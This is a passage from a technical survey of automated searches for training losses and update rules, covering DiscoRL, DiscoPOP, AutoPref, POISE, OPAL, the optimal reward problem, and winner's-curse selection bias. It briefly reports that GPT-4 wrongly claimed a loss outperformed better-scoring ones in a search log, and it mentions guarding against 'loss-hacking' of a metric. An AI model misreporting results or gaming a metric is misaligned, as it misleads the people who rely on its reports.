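Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) returned to the broader search with far more computing power. Their system, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature*. Its central part is a meta-network, which starts out random and is shared by a large population of agents, each in its own environment. The meta-network receives a short stretch of an agent's outputs, the rewards and a marker for the end of an episode. From these it produces targets, and the agent trains on

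loss = D(π target, π) + D(y target, y) + D(z target, z) + auxiliary terms

Here π is the policy, and D measures the gap between an output and its target, much like the KL divergence. The vectors y and z are predictions with no preset meaning; y depends only on what the agent observes, while z also depends on the action it considers. The auxiliary terms train two more outputs whose meanings people did define, one of which is the value of each action. The outer loop computes a meta-gradient from the agents' returns and uses it to adjust the meta-network.

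The first version, Disco57, learned from the 57 standard Atari games. Disco103 also used ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. A reader's summary of the article, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives these figures:

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 128 | 206 |
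| Computing | 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | 13.86 | similar |
| Crafter | competitive | human level |
| Sokoban | lower than Disco103 | close to the best method, MuZero |

The Atari score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play conventionally gets 0 and a human player 1. According to the summary, Disco57 scored higher than all published hand-made rules. But it was discovered on these same games, so the score doesn't show that the rule works elsewhere. Better evidence comes from environments that the search had not used. Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen and reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest in NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, without game-specific help. Disco103 did better than Disco57 on every reported benchmark except Atari, which suggests that more varied environments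 produce a better rule.

Later tests in other conditions gave mixed results. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used Disco103 to train small agents for 4 million steps, compared with 200 million in the original Atari tests. Gaspard also ran DiscoRL's discovery procedure on a much smaller scale, using 16 games made from random neural networks and about 616 processor-hours. The table gives average returns over five agents. DQN is a well-known hand-crafted method.

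| Task | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six tasks, and on Seaquest the gap is smaller than the spread between agents. The agents were tiny and read the games' memory instead of the screen, so these results are weak evidence about the published scores. They do suggest that how well a discovered rule works can depend on the conditions in which it was discovered. Gaspard's own rule scored below DQN on all six tasks but beat the untrained rule on every one, so the procedure finds something useful even at small scale.

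*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, on cooperative tasks in which a partner learns at the same time. In the kitchen game Overcooked, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with their usual partners but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In a navigation task, Disco103 started behind MAPPO but moved slightly ahead when training lasted eight times as long.

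### How much of DiscoRL people designed

DiscoRL has a better claim to level 3, a new kind of training signal, than any of the evolved GAN losses. The search determined what agents should predict, and the result doesn't seem to duplicate the value function. Oh and colleagues found that the predictions carry information about large rewards and about how random the policy will later be. According to the summary, they also draw on different parts of the screen than the policy and value outputs do, and predictions about later moments strongly affect the current targets.

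However, people decided that DiscoRL's agent should make free predictions and that a second network should set targets for them. They also designed the agent's architecture, the auxiliary terms, the measure D and the outer loop, and chose return as the outer score. The discriminator in a GAN was a new kind of signal because people had invented the arrangement of two networks. In DiscoRL, people again designed the arrangement, and the search supplied its content. DiscoRL is therefore a partial case of level 3. In a clear case, the search would introduce free predictions without having been given a place for them.

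### Preference losses found on a simulated ant

Nearly all this evidence comes from reinforcement learning in games and simulated robots. In DiscoRL, neither the agent nor the meta-network is a generative model in the usual sense, and the rule doesn't require an agent's outputs to match a dataset. So its success doesn't show that a learned loss would train an image generator or pretrain a language model.

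Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, did test learned losses on language models. They searched for preference losses, which train a model from pairs of outputs of which one was judged better. If P is the probability the model gives to the preferred output and R the probability it gives to the rejected one, training raises

u(P) + λ g(v(P) − v(R))

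The first term makes the model imitate preferred outputs, and the second makes it favour them over rejected ones. The search could choose u, v and g, which were represented by small networks that can only produce increasing functions. This family includes several published losses.

The search used a simulated ant that could already walk and had to learn to walk without one leg. The data consisted of 1,280 pairs of recorded walks. Evolution strategies trained 256 agents at a time and scored them by their true reward, which the agents never received. When 30% of the preference labels were wrong, agents trained with the best evolved loss reached an average reward of 3,417, compared with 2,049 for the best hand-made loss. The agent that produced the good walks scored 3,900.

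Most hand-crafted losses update the model most strongly when it favours the wrong output, and less once it favours the right one. The best evolved losses updated it more strongly after that point. When Alfano and colleagues fixed g to its usual form, however, the search found only a variant of CPO, a known loss.

These losses did not transfer well to language models. The variants of CPO performed about as well as CPO, and the more original losses performed poorly. Alfano and colleagues suspect overfitting to the ant task, where the data covered the possible situations far more densely than any text dataset can. The learned functions had also been trained on only a narrow range of probabilities, and their shape was irregular outside it.

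Alfano and colleagues built the loss that did well on language models by hand, using what they had learned from the search. It begins with imitation and gradually switches to a published preference loss that keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers. They tested it on three combinations of model and dataset, with another language model judging the answers against GPT-4's. The best of three schedules won 35%, 39% and 42% of the comparisons. The best older loss in each case won 33%, 38% and 33%, so only the third gap is clearly larger than the statistical error. After correcting for answer length, the new loss led by about one point in two cases and was two points behind in the other. It is at level 1 because it mixes two known losses. The search contributed an insight rather than a usable objective. DiscoPOP, which has a language model write preference losses as code, searches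 for them directly on language models.

### Update rules without a single loss

The methods of Houthooft et al., Lu et al. and Alfano et al. all learn a loss, a number that training is meant to improve. The Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL learn an update rule, which is a broader category. At each step, the agent reduces a loss that measures the gap between its outputs and their targets. But the meta-network computes new targets from the agent's new outputs, so the loss changes at every step, and there may be no single quantity that falls throughout training.

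Suppose an agent has two predictions, a and b, and a rule sets the targets a − b for the first and b + a for the second. A gradient step on the squared gaps, with the targets held fixed, changes a by −hb and b by ha. These updates have the same form as those of the Dirac-GAN, so the predictions circle in the same way. If the steps followed the gradient of one loss, its slope would be b in the direction of a and −a in the direction of b. Its mixed second derivative would then be 1 in one order and −1 in the other, but the two must agree for a smooth function, so no such loss exists. Ordinary value learning also uses targets that depend on the agent's own predictions, so this was already possible with hand-crafted rules.

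Oh and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the Learned Policy Gradient could in principle cycle or diverge. To test this, they started the same agent with two different sets of predictions in 128 grid worlds and kept its policy fixed. The two sets ended up almost identical, which suggests that the predictions converge in small grids but doesn't guarantee that they will in larger environments.

The word "objective" is therefore ambiguous for systems like DiscoRL. It could mean the loss, which at any one step is just the distance to a temporary target, or the return, which is the outer score that people chose. The return stays fixed throughout, and the discovered rule affects it only through many successive updates.

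## Language models that write loss functions

A language model can write a loss as a few lines of code, so the search isn't limited to a fixed list of operators or coefficients. The published losses in its training text also give it sensible starting points, though they make it harder to judge whether a result is new.

### The propose, test and train loop

In 2023, Ma and colleagues' system Eureka had a language model write reward functions for individual reinforcement-learning tasks. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, looked instead for losses that would work across many tasks. Their program repeats five steps:

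1. It shows GPT-4 several known losses as code, each with the score of a model trained on it.
2. GPT-4 replies with a short line of reasoning, a name and the code for a new loss.
3. The program runs unit tests, for example on the shape of the output. If the code fails, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again.
4. The program trains a model with the new loss and scores it.
5. It adds the score to the conversation and asks for the next loss.

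GPT-4's weights stay the same throughout, so the only record of earlier attempts is the text of the conversation. GPT-4 can use the scores so far when it proposes each new loss function, whereas the GANetic search altered formulas at random.

Lu and colleagues first tried the loop on an image classifier. GPT-4 began with a label-smoothed version of cross-entropy, tuned it, moved on to a squared-error loss that did better, and then combined the two for a further gain. The best three losses also worked with other architectures and when training ran for 100 passes through the data instead of five. Without the scores, GPT-4's proposals were worse and improved less often, so the feedback helps.

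GPT-4's explanations were less reliable. In the published log of one run, it added a margin to the standard loss, and the modified loss scored 7.71. It then wrote that this loss had outperformed two others, although they had scored 7.88 and 7.84. Soon afterwards it made the same kind of mistake about another loss. The loop can tolerate such errors because it selects losses by score, but GPT-4's stated reasons are weak evidence of why a loss works.

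### DiscoPOP's search and scores

The main search was for preference losses. The standard one is direct preference optimization (DPO). As before, P and R are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected outputs. P₀ and R₀ are the same probabilities from a frozen copy of the model, made before this stage of training. DPO works with

ρ = ln(P/P₀) − ln(R/R₀)

which is 0 at the start and rises as the model moves towards the preferred output. If training doubles P and halves R, ρ is 1.39. The loss is

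ln(1 + e^(−βρ))

where β, here 0.05, controls how far the model moves away from the copy.

Each candidate replaced this formula in an existing recipe for training a chatbot with 7 billion weights. Each run took about half an hour on eight A100 processors, so the roughly 100 candidates needed about 400 processor-hours of training, compared with 6,400 for the GANetic searches. The outer score came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. GPT-4, which had also written the losses, graded the answers from 0 to 10.

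Lu and colleagues named one of the new losses DiscoPOP. It is

(1 − s) ln(1 + e^(−βρ)) + s e^(−βρ), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−βρ/τ))

and τ is 0.05. The first part is the DPO loss and the second an exponential loss, and the weight s shifts from one to the other as ρ rises. The table compares DiscoPOP with DPO and three other discoveries. AlpacaEval, which the search did not use, measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's.

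| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2% | 12.8% |
| DPO, model published earlier | 7.810 | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2% | 14.8% |

DiscoPOP beats DPO by 0.028 on MT-Bench, a total of four to five points across 160 graded answers. The two DPO models were trained with the same loss, yet their scores differ by nearly three times as much. With about 100 candidates, some would probably beat DPO by 0.028 through chance.

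The top candidate on MT-Bench, DBAQL, scored below DPO on AlpacaEval. Its 0.5-point deficit in the first AlpacaEval comparison was within the statistical error. The gap was clearer against the chatbot before preference training, which DBAQL beat 72% of the time and DPO beat 79% of the time. DiscoPOP did better than DPO on AlpacaEval, but after correction for length it only matched the previously published DPO model. DPO was slightly ahead in summarising forum posts.

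Lu and colleagues also chose DiscoPOP partly for its results on these further tests, so they are not a fully independent check. *EvoRank* (2026), which applied a similar loop to ranking systems, recommends measuring evaluation noise before starting the search and choosing the winner by a held-out audit.

### Blends of known losses

The seven discoveries in Lu and colleagues' table are all built from three losses: the DPO loss, the exponential loss and the hinge loss (the larger of 1 − βρ and zero). Lu and colleagues had given GPT-4 the DPO and hinge losses in the first message. In their instructions, they also described GPT-4 as deeply familiar with classification losses and asked it to refer to earlier literature where possible, which encouraged recombination.

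One of the seven, CELL, is an equal mixture of the DPO and exponential losses, so it belongs at level 1. PADLL multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9 when ρ is positive or zero and by 0.45 when it is negative, so it gives half as much weight to pairs where the model has moved the wrong way. The losses that Alfano and colleagues evolved on the simulated ant had a similar emphasis. PADLL is also at level 1 because it only reweights a known loss, yet it had the highest AlpacaEval win rate before the correction for length.

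The other five change the mixture according to the model's outputs, which makes them new formulas, though not very different from existing ones. DiscoPOP is the most plausible example of level 2, because its curve has a shape that neither of its ingredients has. *DLC* (2026), which addresses image restoration, restricts the language model to level 1 by design. The language model receives recent quality measurements and returns new weights for an existing set of losses.

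### DiscoPOP's first push is towards the rejected answer

DiscoPOP's unusual shape matters from the first step of training, when βρ is 0 for every pair. The weight s is then ½ and rises at a rate of 1/(4τ), or 5, as βρ increases. The slope of the loss with respect to βρ is

5 × (1 − ln 2) − ½ × ½ − ½ × 1 = 0.78

The first term is the effect of shifting weight from the DPO loss, which is 0.69 at this point, to the exponential loss, which is 1. The other two terms are the slopes of the two losses, each multiplied by its weight.

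At the start of training, the slope of the DPO loss is −0.5. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so DPO raises ρ, while DiscoPOP lowers it. DiscoPOP's first update therefore makes the rejected answer more likely relative to the preferred one.

Lu and colleagues instead report "negative gradients at the starting point", the opposite sign from the calculation. But they also place a local minimum of the loss at ρ = −2.37 and a local maximum at 1.44, so the loss must be rising at 0, as calculated. At the minimum, the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one are about one-eleventh of those in the frozen copy.

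Most pairs don't stay there. In an experiment on movie reviews, 92% of the training pairs were above the local maximum, where the loss pushes towards the preferred answer. Only 1.35% were between the two points, and the reviews in those pairs were unusually close in quality. Lu and colleagues suggest that the dip may catch pairs with noisy labels. They don't explain how the other pairs get past the maximum. Perhaps each update shifts different pairs by different amounts, and those that cross the maximum then continue in the right direction.

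The dip, a local minimum in the loss, can also trap a whole model. When β is lowered to 0.01, ρ has to reach 7.2 instead of 1.44 before the loss pushes it in the other direction. A model trained with this lower β to write positive reviews wrote mostly negative ones. Lu and colleagues also suspect that the local minimum was the cause.

The dip results from what looks like a mistake in GPT-4's code. DPO first multiplies ρ by β, but GPT-4 put ρ itself into the formula for s, which has the same effect as setting τ to 0.05. If it had used βρ, τ would be 1, the slope at the start would be −0.67, and the loss would push towards the preferred answer everywhere. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that five of the seven losses had this kind of scaling problem. They rewrote the formulas so that changing β would no longer change their shape, but kept the dip.

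### AutoPref's behavioural gates

DiscoPOP's unit tests checked that the code ran, but not which direction the loss pushed the model. *AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how a proposed loss behaves before training anything with it. Its networks solve planning problems such as the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The network builds a route one city at a time, and training samples many routes for each map. The shorter route in any pair is preferred, so nobody has to label the pairs by hand and the labels contain no mistakes.

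The language model writes two programs. The first, the pair loss, compares two routes and determines what the network learns from them. The second, the weighting program, also receives the other routes for the same map and determines how much each comparison counts. AutoPref searches for a pair loss with all comparisons weighted equally, freezes the best one, and then searches for the weighting program. If it searched for both at once, researchers could not tell from a poor score which program caused it. Gu and colleagues accept that searching separately may miss programs that work well only together.

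Each candidate must pass four gates:

- Its code runs quickly and returns finite losses and gradients.
- Swapping the preferred and rejected routes reverses the signs of the gradients.
- Changing the units or the zero point of the route costs leaves the loss almost unchanged.
- Its weights vary enough to differ from equal weighting. This gate applies only to weighting programs.

AutoPref briefly trains a network with each surviving candidate, once from scratch and once from a partly trained state, and compares the results with those of a published preference loss. It then keeps good candidates that differ in structure, because the language model otherwise tends to produce small variations on one successful formula.

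Gu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of four problem families: the travelling salesman problem, vehicle routing and two kinds of factory scheduling. They then used the finished objectives to train new networks on three sizes of each problem, two of which the search had not used. The table shows the average gap between the networks' solutions and a conventional solver's, as a percentage of the cost of the solver's solution. The hand-designed column gives the best result from three earlier methods.

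| Problem | Search size, hand-designed | Search size, AutoPref | Largest size, hand-designed | Largest size, AutoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 0.16 | 0.09 | 10.64 | 9.40 |
| Vehicle routing | 1.23 | 1.02 | 6.97 | 3.41 |
| Flow shop | −1.51 | −1.72 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Job shop | 8.11 | 7.63 | 7.70 | 7.64 |

A negative number means the network beat the conventional solver. AutoPref had the lowest cost in all 12 settings, and it halved the gap on the largest vehicle-routing problems. Most of the other gains are small, and the tables include no measure of spread, so the smallest may be noise. All the methods had the same architecture and training budget, which makes the comparison fairer than most comparisons of evolved GAN losses. But a search fitted AutoPref's objectives to each family, while the older losses were general formulas.

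For the travelling salesman problem, let Δp be the preferred route's log-probability minus the other route's, and Δo the difference in length. Apart from limits on extreme values, the pair loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = αΔp (1 − bq) and q = Δo / (1 + Δo)

Here α and b are constants, with b between 0 and 1. The outer formula is again the logistic loss from DPO, and the factor 1 − bq is new. If b is 0.5 and two routes differ in length by 1, q is 0.5 and the network's margin is multiplied by 0.75. BOPO, a published loss, instead enlarges the margin when the routes differ more. The weighting program compensates for the reduced margin by giving more weight to pairs with a large difference in length or a large Δp in either direction.

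This objective barely reaches level 2. On 100-city maps, the new pair loss alone shortened the average route by 0.0039 and the new weighting alone by 0.0011. Together they shortened it by 0.0067, which is less than 0.1% of its length.

The gates encode much of what people already knew about preference losses. Gu and colleagues decided that a loss must respond to which route is better and should not depend on units. They also chose the information each program receives, including every route's rank and measures of how varied the sampled routes are. The language model had to find formulas within these principles, so the results are not evidence that it could have found the principles. Lu, Kuba and colleagues similarly built the conditions for a valid penalty into their network.

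The gates are also looser than they appear. A loss that always favoured the longer route would pass the swap test as Gu and colleagues define it, although they say elsewhere that the tests preserve the intended direction. The loss they found for the travelling salesman problem depends on the absolute difference in length, so it satisfies the third gate only if the gate allows some tolerance or AutoPref rescales the lengths first. A strict test of direction would have rejected DiscoPOP, much as a test for strict propriety would have rejected Baikal.

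### POISE and reinforcement learning on maths problems

In *POISE*, the language model can change more of the training procedure. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, used this system to modify GRPO, a common method for training language models by reinforcement learning. For each maths problem, the model in training writes eight answers, and a program gives each one a reward. GRPO then computes

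advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage. If one answer in eight is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and the wrong ones −0.38.

Gemini 3 Pro proposed the changes, wrote the code and analysed each training run. POISE stored Gemini's written diagnosis with the code and scores, so later proposals could build on failures as well as successes. The model being trained was small, with 1.5 billion weights, and learned from 5,000 problems. Xia and colleagues tested 64 algorithms, including GRPO itself.

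The best variant raised the overall score, a weighted average of six mathematics benchmarks, from 47.8 to 52.5. On AIME25, the 2025 edition of a competition for school students, it solved 13 of 30 problems (43.3%) instead of 8 (26.7%), where a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is right. AIME25 has a weight of 0.2 in the overall score, so the five extra problems account for about 70% of the gain. The variant scored slightly below GRPO on two of the other benchmarks.

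The models did not train on the benchmarks, which Xia and colleagues describe as held-out, but POISE used the overall benchmark score to choose which variants to develop. The winner's score is therefore probably inflated by selection. About two dozen of the 63 variants beat GRPO, and the worst scored 14.1. Training GRPO and the winner several times each and testing them on new problems would give a better estimate of the gain.

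### POISE's two main mechanisms

Xia and colleagues credit much of the improvement to "analytic-variance scaling", which divides by

√(average of squared rewards − square of average reward)

This is another way to write the standard deviation, so the formula is the same as GRPO's except for a minimum value that prevents division by very small numbers. An earlier variant in the search, BN-GRPO, instead divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch and scored 44.2. The next variant returned to separate groups and scored 50.9. It also had a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a weaker incentive for varied output. Its gain over GRPO must therefore come from those changes, the minimum value or chance, and the variant does not get past level 1.

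The second mechanism, validity masking, changes the formula itself. Suppose four of the eight answers have an invalid format and earn −1, three are valid but wrong and earn 0, and one is right and earns 1. The average is −0.375, so GRPO gives the valid but wrong answers a positive advantage of 0.54 and makes them more likely. Validity masking computes the average and standard deviation from the valid answers only, and gives the invalid ones a fixed penalty. Without the smoothing that Xia and colleagues add, the valid but wrong answers would have an advantage of −0.58 and the right one 1.73.

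This gives the final variant a level 2 formula, although the rewards still come from the same kinds of check. The variant also penalizes long wrong answers less and adjusts the incentive for varied output during training. No experiment tested these parts separately, and Xia and colleagues treat their explanations as hypotheses.

The winner descended from BN-GRPO, which had scored below GRPO. In 11 of the 21 rounds that Xia and colleagues could compare, the strongest descendant came from a parent that did not have the highest score in its round.

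People can also redirect the search with a written instruction. In a second run, Xia and colleagues asked for algorithms that shortened the model's answers without losing accuracy. The best of ten new variants cut the average length from 474 words to 336 and scored 51.7 overall. This variant rewards brevity only in correct answers, and more strongly on problems the model usually solves. Another variant meant to shorten answers lengthened them by a third, and its overall score dropped to 27.8.

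### OPAL rewrites the update program during training

*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang et al., 2026) introduced OPAL, in which an agent intervenes during a training run. DiscoPOP, AutoPref and POISE revise the objective only after a run finishes. OPAL's agent, Claude Opus 5.5, can rewrite two programs. One measures aspects of training that the agent chooses, such as whether successive gradients point in opposite directions. The other turns the gradients into weight changes.

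OPAL's edits mostly change how training lowers the loss. The agent changed learning rates for separate parts of a network, switched some weights to a different update rule and stored others with higher numerical precision. In one image generator, it traced 17 of 18 sudden jumps in the gradient to a single component and limited that component's effect on the rest of the network.

Many of the runs improved on the recipe they started from. One image generator reached an FID of 1.83, compared with 2.18 for the official recipe. A small language model for Amharic reached 81.1 bits per sentence, where lower is better, compared with 83.5. But an ordinary sweep of learning rates found a fixed recipe that did slightly better, at 80.9. When OPAL started from that recipe, it reached 80.7. Most of these experiments ran only once.

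The agent's roughly 100 decisions for the image generator cost $6.42, compared with around $510 for the processor time used in training. If training continues while the agent works, a run takes 1% to 14% longer.

*RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) extended the approach by carrying instructions and tested code from one run to the next. Its set-up keeps the model, data and loss fixed, so most work of this kind doesn't reach level 1.

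One of OPAL's experiments is a borderline case. Bai and colleagues inserted four stretches of random images and labels into a classifier's training data without telling the agent. The first two stretches lowered the classifier's accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points. The agent then wrote a filter that held back any batch whose loss was far above recent values. The third stretch lowered accuracy by 12 points, and the fourth had no effect on it. Holding back a batch gives its loss a weight of zero, so the agent had in effect reweighted the training objective, which is level 1.

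In another experiment, a tenth of the training labels were wrong and the agent could see the loss on a separate validation set. Bai and colleagues normalised the network's outputs to prevent "loss-hacking". They don't describe what they were guarding against, but rescaling a classifier's outputs can lower its logarithmic loss without making it classify more images correctly. With this precaution, OPAL's classifier reached 78.6% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for the standard method and 77.5% for that method with averaged weights.

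## The score that ranks candidate objectives, and search without one

Evolutionary algorithms, meta-gradients and language models propose losses in very different ways, but the searches that use them all try to solve the same problem:

find the J in the search space that maximises S(train(J))

J is a candidate loss, train(J) is the model trained with it, and S is the outer score. For a metric where lower is better, such as FID, S is the negative of the metric. Training is partly random, for example in the starting weights, so a search would ideally average S over several runs of each candidate.

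S sets the goal of the search, and J is a means to it, because J affects the outcome only through the trained model. Suppose an image generator trained on loss A has an FID of 5 but produces only 600 of the 1,000 kinds of picture in the data, while one trained on loss B has an FID of 6 and produces 950 kinds. Ranking by FID keeps A and ranking by variety keeps B, regardless of their formulas.

A learner often can't train on S itself because S has no usable gradient. Even when it can, it may reach a higher S by training on something else.

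### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied this effect in reinforcement learning. They distinguish an agent's reward, which it learns from at every step, from its fitness, which measures how well it does over its lifetime. The optimal reward function for a given agent and range of environments is the one that leads to the highest average fitness. This is the same formula, with the reward as J, a lifetime of learning as train(J) and fitness as S. Finding that function is called the optimal reward problem, which is also the title of Sorg's thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011).

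In one experiment, simulated agents lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed from agent to agent. Eating made an agent not hungry for one step, and each such step added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step. The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so a reward function consisted of four numbers. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best was:

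| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Fitness depends only on hunger, but this reward function also penalises thirst. A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst had such a penalty. The size of the penalty also mattered, because agents with too strong an incentive to drink did not eat often enough.

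The agents used Q-learning, which finds the best behaviour for any reward if it has unlimited experience. An agent that lived forever could therefore have learned to drink even if it were rewarded only for eating. It would have to trace the value of the food back to the water, step by step across the grid, whereas the penalty gives it a signal as soon as it drinks. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, that well-designed internal rewards can help a limited agent serve its designer's goals.

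The best J thus depends on the learner's limits, and may change with the network, the data or the length of training. This would help explain why preference losses evolved on a simulated ant did poorly on language models. It also suggests that a learner with fewer limits has less to gain from a new objective.

### One measure or several

A search that optimizes a single measure can improve it at the expense of whatever that measure leaves out. The usual remedy is to combine several measures in a weighted sum, as TaylorGAN did, but then the weights help define the search's goal. If a person doubles the weight on one measure, a different loss may rank first.

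A search can also keep a Pareto archive, which contains every candidate that no other candidate beats on all measures. This avoids weighting the measures in advance, but somebody still has to pick from the archive. *EvoRank*, a system that searches for ways to rank hotels, keeps such an archive for relevance, bookings and revenue. One of its final programs did best on relevance and bookings and another did best on revenue, and the search could not determine which one a travel company should prefer.

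### Short trial runs

Most searches save time by giving each candidate only a short training run. As with meta-gradients that look only a few steps ahead, this favours early progress. Suppose that after t hours of training, a model's error is

0.20 + 0.6 e^(−t/5) with loss A

0.10 + 0.8 e^(−t/20) with loss B

After ten hours, the error is 0.28 for A and 0.59 for B, so a search with ten-hour trials discards B. After 100 hours, B has the lower error, at 0.11 compared with 0.20 for A.

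Wu, Ren and Liao (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, measured this kind of bias for learning rates. When a program tuned the learning rate for the best result after 100 steps, it chose values that were too small by multiple orders of magnitude. Small steps immediately reduce the random jitter in training, but the slower progress they cause only becomes clear later.

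Short trials probably also favour conventional losses, because an unfamiliar loss may need longer training or different settings before its advantages appear. This is an inference, since Wu and colleagues did not test losses. One compromise is to screen candidates with short trials, then train the best ones for longer before choosing a winner, which uses less compute than a full run for every candidate.

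### The best of 100 equal candidates

Suppose 100 candidate losses are all equally good, and each produces a classifier that labels 80% of pictures correctly in the long run. A search tests each classifier on 400 pictures. The measured accuracy then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

If the classifiers' mistakes are independent, the highest of 100 such measurements is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true accuracy. The winner therefore appears to be 85% accurate, a gain of five points, even though the search has improved nothing. The chance that at least one candidate scores above 84% is about 90%.

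The error grows slowly with the number of candidates and would be 2.1 points for the best of four and 3.5 for the best of 16. It shrinks with the square root of the number of test pictures, so 40,000 pictures would cut it from five points to half a point.

Real candidates differ, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that part. If the true scores have a standard deviation of s and the measurement noise one of e, then on average

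true lead = measured lead × s² / (s² + e²)

where both leads are over the average candidate. With s = 1 and e = 2 in the example, a fifth of the lead is real. The best of 100 would appear to be 5.6 points above average and would actually be 1.1 points above. The search has found something, but much less than its own records suggest.

Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrite their own instructions in a loop. Each round produces four new versions, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current version. When a loop reused the same 16 test questions, its final score overstated the true accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, it overstated accuracy by one to five points. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not reliably improve the final result. Scoring the starting and final versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used removed the bias on average,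 although single estimates were still off by about six points.

These loops changed instructions instead of losses, but their selection step is the same as in a search for objectives, such as the one that found DiscoPOP.

### EvoRank's two campaigns

*EvoRank* is a useful example of how to check for selection errors because it ran the same loop twice, once on losses alone and once on a larger search space. The task was to order the hotels in a travel site's search results, using data from 399,000 searches on Expedia. The main measure, NDCG@10, is 1 when the hotels that people booked or clicked are as near the top of the list as possible.

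In the first campaign, a language model rewrote only the training objective. Each candidate trained on just 8,000 searches to save time, so training took 5 to 40 seconds. Scores rose steadily, but when the developers tested the winners on 60,000 searches the loop had never used, the best evolved objective beat its starting objective by only 0.0002. Random changes with the same budget did as well or better, and ordinary tuning of a standard method beat both.

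Changing one component of the loss typically moved the true score by less than 0.005, which was smaller than the uncertainty in each measurement (±0.007 to 0.009). Giving the language model expert advice made the search faster but did not improve the gain that carried over to new data, and detailed feedback had no measurable effect. Increasing the number of searches used for scoring from 1,600 to 6,000 halved the noise and tripled the gain that carried over.

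The second campaign let the language model change the input features, the choice of models and the way of combining them, as well as the loss. The developers followed this procedure:

1. Measure the noise in the score.
2. Build one promising candidate by hand, and continue only if its gain is at least 2.5 times the noise.
3. Run the search, along with a standard method that gets equal tuning.
4. Score the winner on a large set of held-out data, and count only that result.

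The hand-built candidate gained 0.013 and passed. Three 50-round searches, costing about ten dollars each, then all found programs that beat the tuned standard method on the held-out searches. The best program beat it by 0.0057, with a 95% interval of 0.0041 to 0.0073. About 70% of the apparent gains remained.

Tuning affected the comparison even after this audit. When the developers trained one of the discovered programs and the standard method on the full dataset, the winner depended on the settings:

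| Method | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Standard, tuned on the small sample | 0.4349 |
| Discovered, tuned on the small sample | 0.4490 |
| Standard, tuned on the full dataset | 0.4544 |
| Discovered, with those same settings | 0.4619 |

The loss contributed little to any of this. On the full dataset, every objective from the first campaign, including the standard one, scored within 0.001 of the others. This fits the idea that a less limited learner gains less from a new objective. The evidence comes from one dataset and decision-tree models, so a search for GAN losses, where the differences between objectives can be much larger, might well pass the test in step 2.

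This kind of audit protects against choosing an objective that scored well by chance, but not against a poor choice of S. If FID rewards the wrong qualities in a picture, it will reward them in held-out pictures too.

### A score for choosing scores

Suppose a system is to replace S itself, which would be level 4. To pick the best replacement by search, it needs a way to rank scores:

find the S that maximises S₂(search(S))

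Here search(S) is what an objective search produces using S, and S₂ is another score. Choosing S₂ by search would require an S₃, and so on. The number of training runs also multiplies, since trying 100 scores with 100 losses each takes 10,000 runs.

In automated mathematics, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches for measures of how interesting a mathematical idea is. Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that the system still evaluates those measures by a single criterion, the production of concepts.

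The chain of scores has to stop somewhere, and in practice it nearly always stops with a person, who picks a score such as FID or the points in a game. It could also stop with a process that selects without a target, as natural evolution does when some organisms leave more descendants than others. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the development of technology, mathematics and art also has no unified final goal.

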